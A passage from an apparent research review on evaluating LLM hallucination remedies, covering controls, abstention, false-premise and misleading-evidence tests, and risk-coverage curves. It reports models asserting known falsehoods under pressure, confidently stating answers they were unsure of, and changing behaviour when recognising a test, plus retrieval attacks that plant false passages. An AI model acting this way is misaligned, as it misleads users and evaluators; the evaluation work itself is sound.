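| None | 17% |
| Ten targeted features | 35% |
| Ten randomly chosen features | 29% |
| Random direction of equal strength | 15% |
| Targeted features, reversed | 19% |

The targeted adjustment looks highly specific compared with the random direction, but much less so compared with the ten random features, which produced two thirds of the improvement. With about 100 responses per condition, the gap between 35% and 29% could easily be due to chance. If Mai and colleagues had used only the random direction as a control, they would have had much stronger grounds for crediting the chosen features.

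Placebos can also have unintended effects. Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words such as "Cerulean", and the models chose them almost as often as "Unknown". One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of models repairing their own code, uses a placebo that keeps the task and layout but replaces the informative part of the prompt with empty content. The pilot version damaged the task itself, and the study's records document the correction. Testing two or three placebos with different wording would reveal many such problems, because the placebos are unlikely to share the same defect.

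### Equal computation

Many remedies call the model several times or have it reason for longer. Extra computation often raises accuracy by itself, so the control should get the same amount. The usual method is to ask the plain question several times and take the most common answer. This vote should always produce an answer unless the remedy also abstains, because otherwise the control mixes the effect of extra computation with the effect of abstaining.

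*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) used such a control on FRAMES and the four-hop questions from MuSiQue. It compared one model working alone with systems in which several copies of a model divide up the question, criticize each other or answer independently. Every system had the same total budget of reasoning tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. With 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% accuracy over four models and both question sets, against 37.6% for a team working in sequence and 38.0% for a debate. Tran and Kiela conclude that many reported advantages of teams come from extra computation. They measured accuracy, not hallucination, so the results don't show whether teams turn wrong answers into abstentions.

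Systems with equal token budgets don't necessarily use the same number of tokens. When Tran and Kiela allowed 100 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone got 37% of the FRAMES questions right, while the sequential team got 65%. They found that a single call to Gemini often produced much less visible reasoning than its budget allowed, while a team's several calls produced more. A fair comparison should therefore account for the tokens each system used as well as its limit.

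A vote isn't a demanding control for a model that tends to repeat its mistakes, as GPT-5.1 did on MuSiQue. For such a model, researchers should also try one longer attempt with the same number of tokens.

### Random abstention at equal coverage

A remedy that makes a model abstain more will usually reduce the wrong-answer share, even if it has no idea which answers are wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, point out that withholding answers at random would do this "without improving a single decision". (This is a different group from the one that studied snowballing.) The expected result is easy to calculate:

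wrong-answer share with random abstention = original wrong-answer share × coverage

If a model answers every question and gets 20% wrong, withholding a quarter of its answers at random reduces wrong answers to 15% of all questions, but the error rate among the answers it still gives stays at 20%. Only a larger reduction shows that the remedy withholds wrong answers more often than right ones or improves the answers themselves.

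*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested a remedy called Chain-of-Self-Questioning. The model first lists the facts it needs to answer a question, then states its belief about each one with a confidence from 0 to 100. If the average confidence is at least 90, it answers using those beliefs. Otherwise it replies "I don't know". Şenol tested eleven models on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which are not multi-hop. The table compares the remedy with a prompt that told the models to think silently before answering.

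| Model | Wrong, ordinary prompt | Coverage with remedy | Wrong, random abstention (calc.) | Wrong, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eleven | 13.1% | 87.6% | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.7% | 80.4% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 17.7% | 76.0% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 10.8% | 91.8% | 9.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.5% | 91.9% | 9.6% | 8.7% |

The share of wrong answers fell by 4.2 percentage points on average, and random abstention would account for about 1.6 of them. The other 2.6 points are an improvement over random abstention, and the remedy did better than that control for all eleven models. For Claude 5 Sonnet and GPT-5.5, the improvement was only about one point, or seven to ten of the 817 questions.

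Şenol also compared the abstentions with the answers that models gave under the ordinary prompt. In about 69% of abstentions, the model had answered the question correctly, which the paper calls "lost value". Random abstention would have produced more lost value, about 87%, because the models were right 87% of the time. The average model abstained on about 100 questions, including roughly 31 it had answered wrongly. The same number of questions chosen at random would have included about 13 wrong answers, and was unlikely to include more than 19.

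To separate better answers from better abstentions, Zhang and colleagues use an exact identity:

wrong answers after = wrong answers before − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

Net corrections are the wrong answers that the remedy corrected, minus the right answers that it made wrong. Under Chain-of-Self-Questioning, the average model's wrong answers fell by 34, from about 107 to 73. Withholding wrong answers accounts for about 31 of these, which leaves only about three net corrections. Even those three may come from a difference in scoring, because Şenol counted badly formatted replies as wrong under the ordinary prompt but put them in a separate category under the remedy. There were between four and five such replies per model under the ordinary prompt. So there is little sign that self-questioning improved the answers, and it mainly helped the models choose which questions to decline.

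The study can't show whether the elaborate procedure was necessary for that. The comparison prompts required the models to pick an option, and Şenol confirms that the experiment didn't include an ordinary prompt that allowed abstention. Other tests give little indication of what such a prompt would have done. Permission to abstain had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions in one study, but it led some models to decline about half of them in another. The test also lacked a control that used the same amount of computation. The paper lists three stages per question, but the confidence prompt runs once for every listed fact, so a question with four facts takes six calls.

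Random abstention would account for a larger share of the reduction on ordinary short-answer questions. On 300 items from the Natural Questions set, the average share of wrong answers across five models fell from 41.2% to 27.4%, at 83% coverage. Random abstention would have lowered it to 34.2%, about half of that reduction.

Averaging the confidences is a poor rule for multi-hop questions, even though the method's list of needed facts resembles a list of sub-questions. If a model's confidence is 100% for three hops and 60% for the fourth, the average is 90% and the model answers, but the chance that the whole chain is right is only 60%.

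For a multi-hop test, the random control should also match coverage separately for each number of hops. Suppose a model gets 20% of 50 two-hop questions and 50% of 50 four-hop questions wrong, for 35 wrong answers in total. A rule that withholds answers to 20 randomly chosen four-hop questions leaves 25 wrong answers on average, while withholding 20 answers at random from the whole set leaves 28. The rule leaves three fewer wrong answers only because it selects questions with more hops, since it doesn't use any information about which facts the model can recall.

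Even with these adjustments, random abstention is a weak opponent. A harder test is to withhold the answers in which the original model was least confident. Zhang and colleagues did this with three open models on three sets of factual questions, comparing the original model plus a confidence filter with TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain. When the filter used the probability that the model gave its answer, 59% of the answers it withheld were wrong. When it asked the model several times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, the figure was 85%. TruthRL's was 84%. TruthRL still had fewer errors at the same coverage, but against the better filter its advantage came from improved answers, not from better choices about when to abstain. (These comparisons use one level of coverage at a time, whereas a full risk-coverage curve would show whether the result holds at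 others.)

### A multi-hop test with retrieval

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash) tested a search tool on 80 multi-hop questions that an AI system wrote and people corrected. Qwen2.5 32B answered each question once from memory and once with access to Wikidata. The answers from memory were the only baseline. The abstract mentions three prompt-only baselines, but the items it lists are graders.

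| Grader | Hallucinated answers, from memory | Hallucinated answers, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara's detector | 49 of 80 | 18 of 80 |
| AIMon's detector | 54 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Judge model | 49 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

A fourth measure, applied only to the retrieval system, checked whether the retrieved material supported its answers. The material supported 54 of the 79 answers assessed. Five of the other 25 passed all three graders in the table.

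The improvement is too large and consistent to be due to chance. As scored by the Vectara detector, 34 answers changed from hallucinated to factual with retrieval, and only three changed the other way. But a significance test can't show which part of the system was responsible, and the two conditions differed in several ways. The retrieval system's prompt had it alternate between reasoning and using tools, which it could call repeatedly. It could also read up to 8,000 words from a Wikipedia article, so the retrieved material didn't come only from Wikidata.

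Even without retrieval, a correct plan raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a newer model of about the same size, by up to 26 points, depending on the question set. The Wikidata system gained 39 points, as scored by the Vectara detector. Retrieval probably contributed a good part of that gain, but the study design doesn't let us estimate how much.

Alsayyed and colleagues also wrote the reference answers mainly from Wikipedia, which only the retrieval system could access. This may have exaggerated the benefit of retrieval. The AIMon detector penalizes statements that the reference doesn't support, so a true detail recalled from memory could count as a hallucination if the reference omitted it. The retrieval system was more likely to repeat details from the articles used to write the references.

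The comparison did keep the model and its settings the same, which rules out a stronger model as the explanation. The researchers could isolate the effect of retrieval by adding a version with the same reasoning prompt and number of calls, but with tools that return facts about unrelated entities. Comparing Wikidata alone with Wikipedia alone would test their more specific claim that structured data helps. All versions would need the same permission to abstain, since useless search results would justify declining to answer.

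### The case for simple baselines

Running every control requires a lot of grading. With five conditions, eleven models and 817 questions, a researcher has to grade about 45,000 answers, and more if some conditions take several attempts. Small research groups may have to choose between more controls and more questions, and a test with 80 questions already has a wide margin of error.

A plain prompt can also be the most realistic comparison. A company deciding whether to add a search tool to its chatbot wants to know how the new system compares with its current one, and it may not care whether the benefit comes from the retrieved facts or from the extra reasoning. Şenol similarly presents the ordinary prompts as a way to measure the drawbacks of adding a gate, which is a reasonable comparison for someone whose current system always answers.

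This defense works for a claim about a whole system, but not for a claim about why the system works, such as that self-questioning or Wikidata reduced hallucinations. A company that compared Hintsanen's full method only with a plain prompt would see a large improvement and might pay for 22 calls per question, even though one added instruction gave the same result on GPT-4o.

Realism can also be a reason not to use a plain prompt as the control. Many companies already tell their chatbots to admit uncertainty, so a baseline that must always answer may be worse than anything they would use. In that case, the realistic comparison is the prompt that lets the model abstain.

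The two most important controls for a remedy that abstains are random abstention and a prompt that permits abstention. Researchers have little reason to omit them, because both take little work. Random abstention requires one multiplication, using figures the researchers already have, and the prompt needs only one more run per model. For a remedy that always answers, equal computation and a placebo are more important. Remedies aimed at false premises also need matching questions with true premises, to catch a model that has started rejecting every premise, true or false.

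## How do adversarial prompts change the measured rate?

Franz Kafka never won a Nobel Prize, so "In what year did the author of *The Trial* win the Nobel Prize?" has no correct answer. A model that correctly identifies Kafka at the first hop may detect the false assumption at the second. If it misidentifies the author as Thomas Mann, it probably won't, because Mann did win the prize, in 1929, and the assumption therefore looks true.

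This is an adversarial prompt, meaning one that somebody designed to draw out errors. The main kinds are false premises, misleading text and pressure.

| Manipulation | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The question assumes that Kafka won the prize | Reject the assumption |
| Misleading text | A document in the prompt names Mann as the author of *The Trial* | Notice the error, or abstain |
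| Pressure | The user insists that the year was 1929, or demands a year with no hedging | Keep to what it knows |

One false sentence in the supplied text is enough to mislead a model, even if every other document about Mann and his prize is accurate, because 1929 then follows from what the model has read. Pressuring the model adds no evidence. A demand for "just the year" works partly by ruling out the right response, since a model can't reject an assumption with a four-digit number.

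To measure the effect of misleading text or pressure alone, researchers need a question with a true premise, such as "In what year did the author of *The Magic Mountain* win the Nobel Prize?" Thomas Mann won it in 1929. If a document gives 1930, or the user insists on 1930, that is the only adversarial element. The same question about *The Trial* already has a false premise, because Kafka never won the prize, so a wrong answer wouldn't show whether the premise or the added text or pressure caused it.

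### False premises in a chain

*MultiHoax* (2025) tests models on 700 multi-hop questions with false premises. Its creators built the questions from Wikipedia, across seven countries and ten subject areas, and reviewed them. They wanted premises that would stay false, and they criticize an earlier set for asking when a season of *Steven Universe* was coming to Hulu, because the premise that it was coming could later become true.

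Each question has a false premise, and models choose from a list of answers. Only "I do not know" counts as correct, because every other answer accepts the premise. Of the six models tested, the best chose it for 46% of the questions, GPT-4o for 23%, and the worst for 5%.

A model can also decline for the wrong reason. It might decline because it has no date for Kafka's prize, without detecting that he never won it. In a follow-up task, models had to identify why the question had no answer, and GPT-4o scored 25%. The paper doesn't give the denominator. If 25% is a share of all 700 questions, GPT-4o picked the right reason slightly more often than it had declined, so it recognized or guessed some false premises only after seeing them written out. If it is a share of the questions GPT-4o declined, the model declined for the right reason on only about 6% of the 700 questions.

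A more basic weakness of the first task is that a program that always chose "I do not know" would score 100%, more than twice the best model's score. The test needs true-premise twins, all of which such a program would get wrong. The question about *The Magic Mountain* is a suitable twin for the one about *The Trial*, since the two differ only in the title of the novel.

Syn-(QA)2, a 2024 dataset, pairs each question that contains a false assumption with a nearly identical one that doesn't. It has 1,165 single-fact pairs and 647 multi-hop pairs. Each multi-hop pair comes from replacing one name in a HotpotQA question with that of a similar person or thing. Models had to say whether each question contained a false assumption. GPT-4 did best on the multi-hop pairs, with 67% accuracy, while always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Llama-2 reported a false assumption in most questions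 regardless of their content, so it would have scored very well on a set containing only questions with false assumptions.

Those models are now very old, and *MultiHoax* objects that edited HotpotQA questions can sound unnatural, which might reveal which ones contain false assumptions. Asking a model whether a question contains a false assumption is also a different task from asking it the question. In a manual check of 200 answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2, multi-hop questions were much harder than single-fact ones, although detection scores for the two kinds had been similar.

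*Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) provides 2,365 pairs of false-premise and ordinary questions, and *(QA)2* (Kim, Htut and colleagues, 2023) requires systems to give adequate answers to ordinary questions as well as questionable ones. But many later sets still consist mostly or entirely of false-premise questions.

### Rejecting true premises

The most detailed results for recent models come from single-fact and medical questions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compares methods for catching false premises on four question sets, including the single-fact half of Syn-(QA)2. In the simplest condition, the model received only the question. Other methods added an instruction to look for false assumptions first, or split the question into its assumptions and fact-checked each one.

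Methods that did better on questions with false premises nearly always did worse on questions with true ones. Asking the question plainly worked best when the premise was true but seldom caught a false premise. Asking the model to identify false premises before answering was among the best methods on false-premise questions, but it tended to do worst on true-premise questions because the model "corrected" assumptions that were right.

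To find out which error matters more, Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and judged that about 13% had a false premise. They then weighted their scores accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false premises + 0.87 × score on true premises

Under this formula, a method must gain 6.7 points on false-premise questions to make up for each point it loses on true-premise ones. Plain questioning scored best, and the method that first looked for false premises scored worst on every set.

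The 13% comes from only 100 questions, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. Wang and colleagues cite higher figures from earlier collections, including 25% in *CREPE* (2022), whose questions came from users of a Reddit forum. At 25%, a method would need to gain only three points for each one it lost. The formula also treats the two errors as equally harmful. Confirming a patient's false belief about a cancer treatment could do far more damage than wrongly disputing a true one, so the weighted ranking is more convincing for trivia than for medicine.

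Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the fact-checking step. They gave models the assumptions directly and asked whether each was true. The table shows results for two recent Google models, the second small enough to run on a personal computer.

| Model and evidence | Syn-(QA)2: false rejected | True accepted | Cancer questions: false rejected | True accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, from memory | 92% | 74% | 93% | 33% |
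| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 94% | 76% | 96% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search and reasoning | 94% | 76% | 98% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, from memory | 98% | 9% | 98% | 23% |

The columns for false assumptions overstate how close the problem is to being solved. They also make Gemma look like the better model because it rejected almost everything, including true assumptions. Even Gemini with web search rejected about a quarter of the true assumptions in Syn-(QA)2. If 13 of every 100 questions had a false assumption and each question had only one assumption to check, Gemini would reject about 33 questions, 12 of them correctly and 21 by mistake.

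Wrongly rejecting true assumptions should be a bigger problem for multi-hop questions. If a system accepts each true assumption 76% of the time, independently, it would accept both assumptions of a two-hop question only 58% of the time and all four of a four-hop question only 34% of the time. A remedy that seems tolerable on single facts could therefore reject most legitimate questions about longer chains.

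### Misleading evidence

An August 2026 study by Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, separates missing evidence from misleading evidence. It used 500 questions from HotpotQA and 500 from Natural Questions, which are mostly single-fact, and gave the models five passages with each question. The passages came in four conditions:

- **Supportive:** every passage was relevant and contained what the question needed.
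- **Degraded:** two of the five passages were distractors, but the question was still answerable.
- **Missing:** all five passages were distractors.
- **Misleading:** one relevant passage had a false answer edited into it, and the other four were distractors.

In one example, the passage named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song. Setiawan's program replaced her name with "Anne Archer" and left the rest of the passage unchanged, including Lynn's date and place of birth. The program could make a clean swap for only 532 of the 1,000 questions. These were easier than the others, so the models should have been more likely to answer them correctly.

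The study has two main measures. The first is the share of questions in the missing and misleading conditions that the model answered when it should have abstained. The second, the false abstention cost, covers only questions that the model answered correctly when it had supportive passages and permission to abstain. It is the share of these that the model declined to answer even though the passages still supported an answer.

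Setiawan tested three small open models (Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) under five policies. Three were prompts. The first didn't mention abstention, the second permitted it, and the third also asked the model to reason about whether the evidence was sufficient. The other two policies used the second prompt, then had the model answer again from memory. The conflict check abstained if the two answers differed. The contradiction check abstained if another program found that a passage contradicted the answer from memory. Both checks kept the original answer if the model was unsure of its memory.

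| Policy | Answered on misleading evidence, Natural Questions (calc.) | Same, HotpotQA (calc.) | False abstention cost, supportive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 81% | 35% | 0.2% |
| Permission to abstain | 63% | 20% | 0% (by definition) |
| Permission and reasoning | 57% | 19% | 5% |
| Conflict check | 18% | 8% | 50% |
| Contradiction check | 19% | 9% | 31% |

When allowed to abstain, the models answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing. A test that only removed documents would have made them look almost perfectly safe. With misleading evidence, they answered 42% of the questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Reasoning about whether the evidence was sufficient helped little, which makes sense because the misleading passage contains enough information for an answer.

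The rates on HotpotQA are much lower, and Setiawan suggests that changing one name in a multi-hop chain often creates an inconsistency that models can detect. However, each HotpotQA question has two relevant passages, and the misleading condition includes an edited version of one, omits the other, and adds four distractors. Models may instead have declined to answer because the chain was incomplete. If so, the HotpotQA rates understate how often a complete but false chain would mislead these models. A fairer test would edit one relevant passage and keep the other.

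### When a correct answer counts as a failure

Setiawan counts every answer based on misleading evidence as a failure, even if the answer is correct. For example, if the prompt contains a page edited to say that Kafka was born in Brno, a model that answers "Prague" still fails. The test measures whether a model detects unreliable evidence, and a correct answer doesn't show that it did, because the answer could come from memory or a lucky guess.

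Setiawan's measure counts an answer as a failure even when the model ignores a bad document and answers correctly from memory. Many people would want a model to do this, and abstaining would be less helpful. Counting these answers as failures hardly affects the result in this study, because only 3% of the answers under the permission prompt were correct. Leaving them out would lower the rate from 42% to about 40%. But these small models could answer only 12% of the questions from memory, and the effect could be larger for a model that can answer more. If a larger model answered 60 of 100 such questions and got 40 of them right from memory, its failure rate would be 60% by Setiawan's measure, but it would have answered only 20% of the questions wrongly. Publishing both figures would let readers choose the one that fits their use.

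A second difficulty is that the prompts told the models to answer using only the supplied passages and, in most cases, to abstain if those were insufficient. A model that read a false passage saying Kafka was born in Brno and answered "Brno" was following these instructions. The study is good evidence that permission to abstain doesn't protect these models from false documents, but weaker evidence that they failed to follow instructions.

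### Prompt-induced hallucination

Some researchers have tried to find prompts whose wording alone causes hallucination. In *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, Sato (2025) asked six models to help develop a scientific prediction method by fusing the periodic table with tarot divination. A control prompt of almost the same length asked for the similarities and differences between the two subjects. A third prompt combined mathematical tilings and traditional crafts, which fit together more sensibly.

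OpenAI's o3 model scored each response from 0 (entirely factual) to 10 ("pure hallucination or speculation"). Responses to the fused prompt scored significantly higher than those to the control, and responses to the tilings prompt scored lowest. Sato concludes that forcing incompatible ideas together causes hallucination.

The evidence for this is thin, because each condition had only one prompt. The model had to invent a theory in the fused condition but compare two existing subjects in the control, and inventing a theory might produce more speculation whatever the subjects were. To separate the effect of fusing subjects from the effect of requesting a new theory, researchers would need many pairs of subjects, each with a fused prompt and a separate prompt that require the same kind of work.

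Sato also treated repeated scores as independent observations, but like repeated runs of the same questions, they are not independent. Each model gave three responses to the fused prompt and two to each of the others. The judge scored every response five times, and Sato counted these scores as 15 observations for the fused prompt and 10 for each of the others.

This matters most for the finding that DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than the ordinary DeepSeek model, which had a p-value of about 4.8%. If scores of the same response had a correlation of just 0.3, the p-value would be about 13%. The test was also one-tailed, meaning it counts only differences in a direction chosen beforehand, yet Sato calls the result surprising. A two-tailed test would give about 10%, even without correcting for repeated scoring. Sato does warn against overinterpreting this comparison.

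The scores may not measure hallucination in the sense of false facts. The judge gave one GPT-4o response 7 out of 10 for drawing fanciful links between chemistry and fate, which is roughly what the user had requested, even though the judge's own explanation included the sentence "No concrete chemical facts are misstated". Sato acknowledges that this differs from ordinary factual hallucination and that people still need to check the scores.

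The fused prompt is better understood as a false-premise question, because it assumes that tarot can be part of a scientific method. Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged that assumption and had the lowest scores. A larger test could include the prompt as a false-premise item, alongside requests to combine subjects that do belong together.

### Pressure and false premises in Claude's system cards

Developers run their own adversarial tests and publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic uses a test called MASK, which pressures a model to assert something it believes to be false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to state a falsehood when it judged the harm to be low. Mythos 5.1 stayed honest 85% of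 the time, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5, so it failed about three times as often as Opus 5.

A model fails on MASK when it says something it knows is false because the prompt pressures it to. Suppose a user presses a model to agree that Kafka won the Nobel Prize, and it agrees while knowing that he didn't. A grader who saw only the answer would record the same error as for a model that knew nothing about Kafka. But a search tool wouldn't fix the error made under pressure, because the model already knows the answer. Researchers can tell the two errors apart by first asking the question without the pressure, as they do when they test sub-questions separately.

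The false-premise figures come from the card that Anthropic published in April for Claude Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that summarizes the card, gives the share of false premises each model handled honestly:

| Model | False premises | MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 90.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | 95.4% |

Haiku 4.5 matched Mythos Preview under pressure but accepted more than twice as many false premises, so a single "adversarial hallucination rate" would hide that difference.

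Anthropic redesigned the false-premise test to make it harder, so these scores aren't comparable with those in earlier cards. If an older card gave a model 90%, the 80% for Mythos Preview wouldn't mean that honesty had declined. Comparisons within the April card are still fair because they use the same test. The September card has no section on false premises, so it doesn't directly update the April figures. The summary also gives no score on matching true premises, and the work by Wang and colleagues shows why one would be useful.

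In a June card, Anthropic described hallucination and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, as markedly lower in Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6.

### How much adversarial rates reveal

Adversarial tests can reveal weaknesses that ordinary ones miss. On closed-book factual questions, Mythos 5.1's net score was within the margin of error of Mythos 5's, but Mythos 5.1 was clearly less honest under pressure. Similarly, Setiawan's models looked safe until the evidence was misleading.

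An adversarial rate also depends on how many prompts or false passages the attacker uses. If each prompt has an independent 5% chance of drawing out a false answer, an attacker who tries ten has a 40% chance of at least one success. The same model can therefore have a per-question rate of 5% or 40%, depending on whether the tester allows one attempt or ten. Setiawan planted one false passage per question, and about a quarter of the responses under the permission prompt repeated the false answer. An earlier attack that Setiawan cites planted five passages and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The models and methods also differed, so the number of passages may explain only part of the gap.

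Nor does such a rate show how often users will get false answers. As with questions chosen because models fail them, somebody picked these prompts for their difficulty. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, researchers need to know what share of real prompts, *f*, resembles the adversarial ones:

overall rate = *f* × adversarial rate + (1 − *f*) × ordinary rate

If a model gives false answers to 40% of adversarial prompts and 10% of ordinary ones, its overall rate is 13.9% when 13% of prompts are adversarial and 10.3% when 1% are. False premises seem common enough in real conversations to make a noticeable difference. Doctored documents are probably much rarer for most users, but their share could rise quickly if someone found it profitable to plant false pages where a search tool would retrieve them.

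A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, and an odd question about tarot or an implausible premise could be a strong hint that it is being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for offering almost no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. The audits covered behavior in general, so the 43% doesn't apply directly to factual questions, but it is still a reason to include prompts from real use.

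### Testing a remedy on both kinds of prompt

Suppose a remedy halves the number of wrong answers on adversarial prompts. It may have made the model more resistant to manipulation, more accurate in general, or simply more reluctant to answer. A two-by-two design separates these effects by testing the model with and without the remedy, on both ordinary and adversarial prompts. Here is an invented example with 100 false-premise questions and their true-premise twins:

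| | True premise: correct | True premise: wrong | False premise: rejected | False premise: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 85 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Remedy | 72 | 8 | 80 | 20 |

The false premises add 30 wrong answers per 100 questions without the remedy and 12 with it. The difference, 18, is the interaction, which measures how much more the remedy reduces wrong answers on adversarial prompts than on ordinary ones. On ordinary questions, the remedy prevents two wrong answers but loses 13 correct ones.

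If 13% of real questions had a false premise, then per 100 questions the remedy would prevent about four wrong answers, add between two and three correct rejections, and lose about 11 correct answers. This trade-off is much worse than a reader would expect from the last column alone.

Setiawan's results provide a real example. The table shows the share of questions the models answered, averaged over both question sets.

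| Policy | Supportive evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to abstain | 79% | 42% |
| Conflict check added | 33% | 13% |
| Contradiction check added | 55% | 14% |

The conflict check looks impressive in the last column, where it removed 68% of the answers. But it also removed 58% of the answers based on good evidence. Withholding 58% of answers at random would have lowered the misleading column to about 17%, so the check was only slightly better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold. The contradiction check did much better, removing 66% of the answers on misleading evidence and 31% on good evidence. (These comparisons are approximate, because only 532 of the 1,000 questions had a misleading version.)

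The size of an interaction depends on whether reductions are measured in percentage points or as a percentage of the starting rate. The conflict check reduced answers by more points on good evidence (46) than on misleading evidence (28), but by a larger percentage on misleading evidence. A remedy that cut wrong answers from 10% to 5% on ordinary prompts and from 40% to 20% on adversarial ones would halve both rates, but the reductions would be 5 and 20 points. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick the one that makes the remedy look more specific to adversarial prompts.

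Interactions are also harder to measure than simple differences because all four rates contribute sampling error. In the invented example, the 18-point interaction would have a margin of error of about 15 points if the four sets of 100 responses are treated as unrelated. Using matched pairs and giving the model the same questions with and without the remedy should usually reduce that margin, but a test with only a few dozen pairs could easily miss an interaction of this size.

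## When is a reduction in hallucination reliable?

Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 multi-hop questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 10. After an update, it gets 20 wrong. The share of wrong answers has fallen by a third, but this could be because the system answers more questions correctly, declines more, or both.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
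| Before the update | 60 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| It knows more | 70 | 20 | 10 | 22% |
| It recognizes its gaps better | 60 | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| It answers less | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% |

A system with more knowledge has learned or looked up missing facts, or has become better at combining the facts it already had. A system that is better at detecting gaps in its knowledge has no new facts, but it declines ten questions it used to get wrong. The system in the last row withholds a third of its answers regardless of whether they are right, as in the random-abstention control, so the answers it still gives are as likely to be wrong as before.

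Real updates mix these changes, and researchers can't always separate them from the counts alone. Suppose the original system could have correctly answered the ten questions it declined. If it started answering those and declined ten it used to get wrong, it would have 70 right, 20 wrong and 10 abstentions, the same as the system that learned ten facts. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by rerunning the original and updated versions with abstention ruled out. A system that only got better at choosing when to abstain would get 70 right before and after the update, while one that had learned ten facts would get ten more right after it.

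In practice, a model can know more facts than others without being better at recognizing what it doesn't know. On *AA-Omniscience*, which tests single facts, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for how often it avoided a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had an accuracy of 60% on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's own set of difficult factual questions, against 41% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was unsure on only 13% of the questions, so it got 27% wrong, or about 31% of those it answered.

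A model can also detect that it is unsure of an answer and still state it confidently. Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" of this in its system card for Claude Opus 5. More facts would help with those particular questions, but the general remedy is to get the model to report its uncertainty.

### The risk-coverage curve

A system's error rate depends partly on how readily it answers, so a single figure describes only one confidence threshold, while a risk-coverage curve shows the error rate at every threshold. To draw the curve, researchers have the system answer every question and attach a confidence to each answer. They rank the answers from most to least confident and, at each point in the ranking, divide the number of errors so far by the number of answers so far.

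The table does this for ten invented answers. The updated system gives the same ten answers but ranks them differently.

| Coverage | Original: confidence | Original: next answer | Original: error rate | Updated: next answer | Updated: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | Right | 0% | Right | 0% |
| 20% | 97% | Right | 0% | Right | 0% |
| 30% | 95% | Right | 0% | Right | 0% |
| 40% | 90% | Wrong | 25% | Right | 0% |
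| 50% | 86% | Right | 20% | Right | 0% |
| 60% | 80% | Right | 17% | Wrong | 17% |
| 70% | 72% | Wrong | 29% | Right | 14% |
| 80% | 60% | Right | 25% | Wrong | 25% |
| 90% | 45% | Wrong | 33% | Wrong | 33% |
| 100% | 30% | Wrong | 40% | Wrong | 40% |

The original system's fourth answer is wrong, so its error rate at 40% coverage is one in four. The fifth is right, which brings the rate down to one in five.

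Suppose the developer raises the original system's confidence threshold for answering from 40% to 85%. Its error rate falls from 33% to 20%, but only because the system has moved along its own curve, from 90% coverage to 50%. The updated system makes no errors at 50% coverage. Its curve is never above the original's and is below it at three points, where it gives the same number of answers with fewer errors. Changing the original system's threshold could not achieve this, so a lower curve is stronger evidence of improvement than a lower error rate at a single point.

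The curves meet at 100% coverage because ranking makes no difference once the system answers every question. The update therefore improved recognition but added no knowledge. If the system had learned new facts, the curve would have dropped at 100% coverage too.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that is overconfident about everything can still have an excellent curve. For a multi-hop question, though, researchers should rank answers by confidence in the whole chain, since averaging confidence over the hops can put the answers in the wrong order.

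Curves are also noisy at the left end, where each rate is calculated from only a few answers. If two curves cross, the better system depends on the coverage a user needs.

### Search agents trained to abstain

*To Answer or to Abstain* (July 2026) uses multi-hop questions and reports enough settings to compare training methods in this way. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to search Wikipedia and answer questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They first trained it to imitate 5,000 search sessions by a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward.

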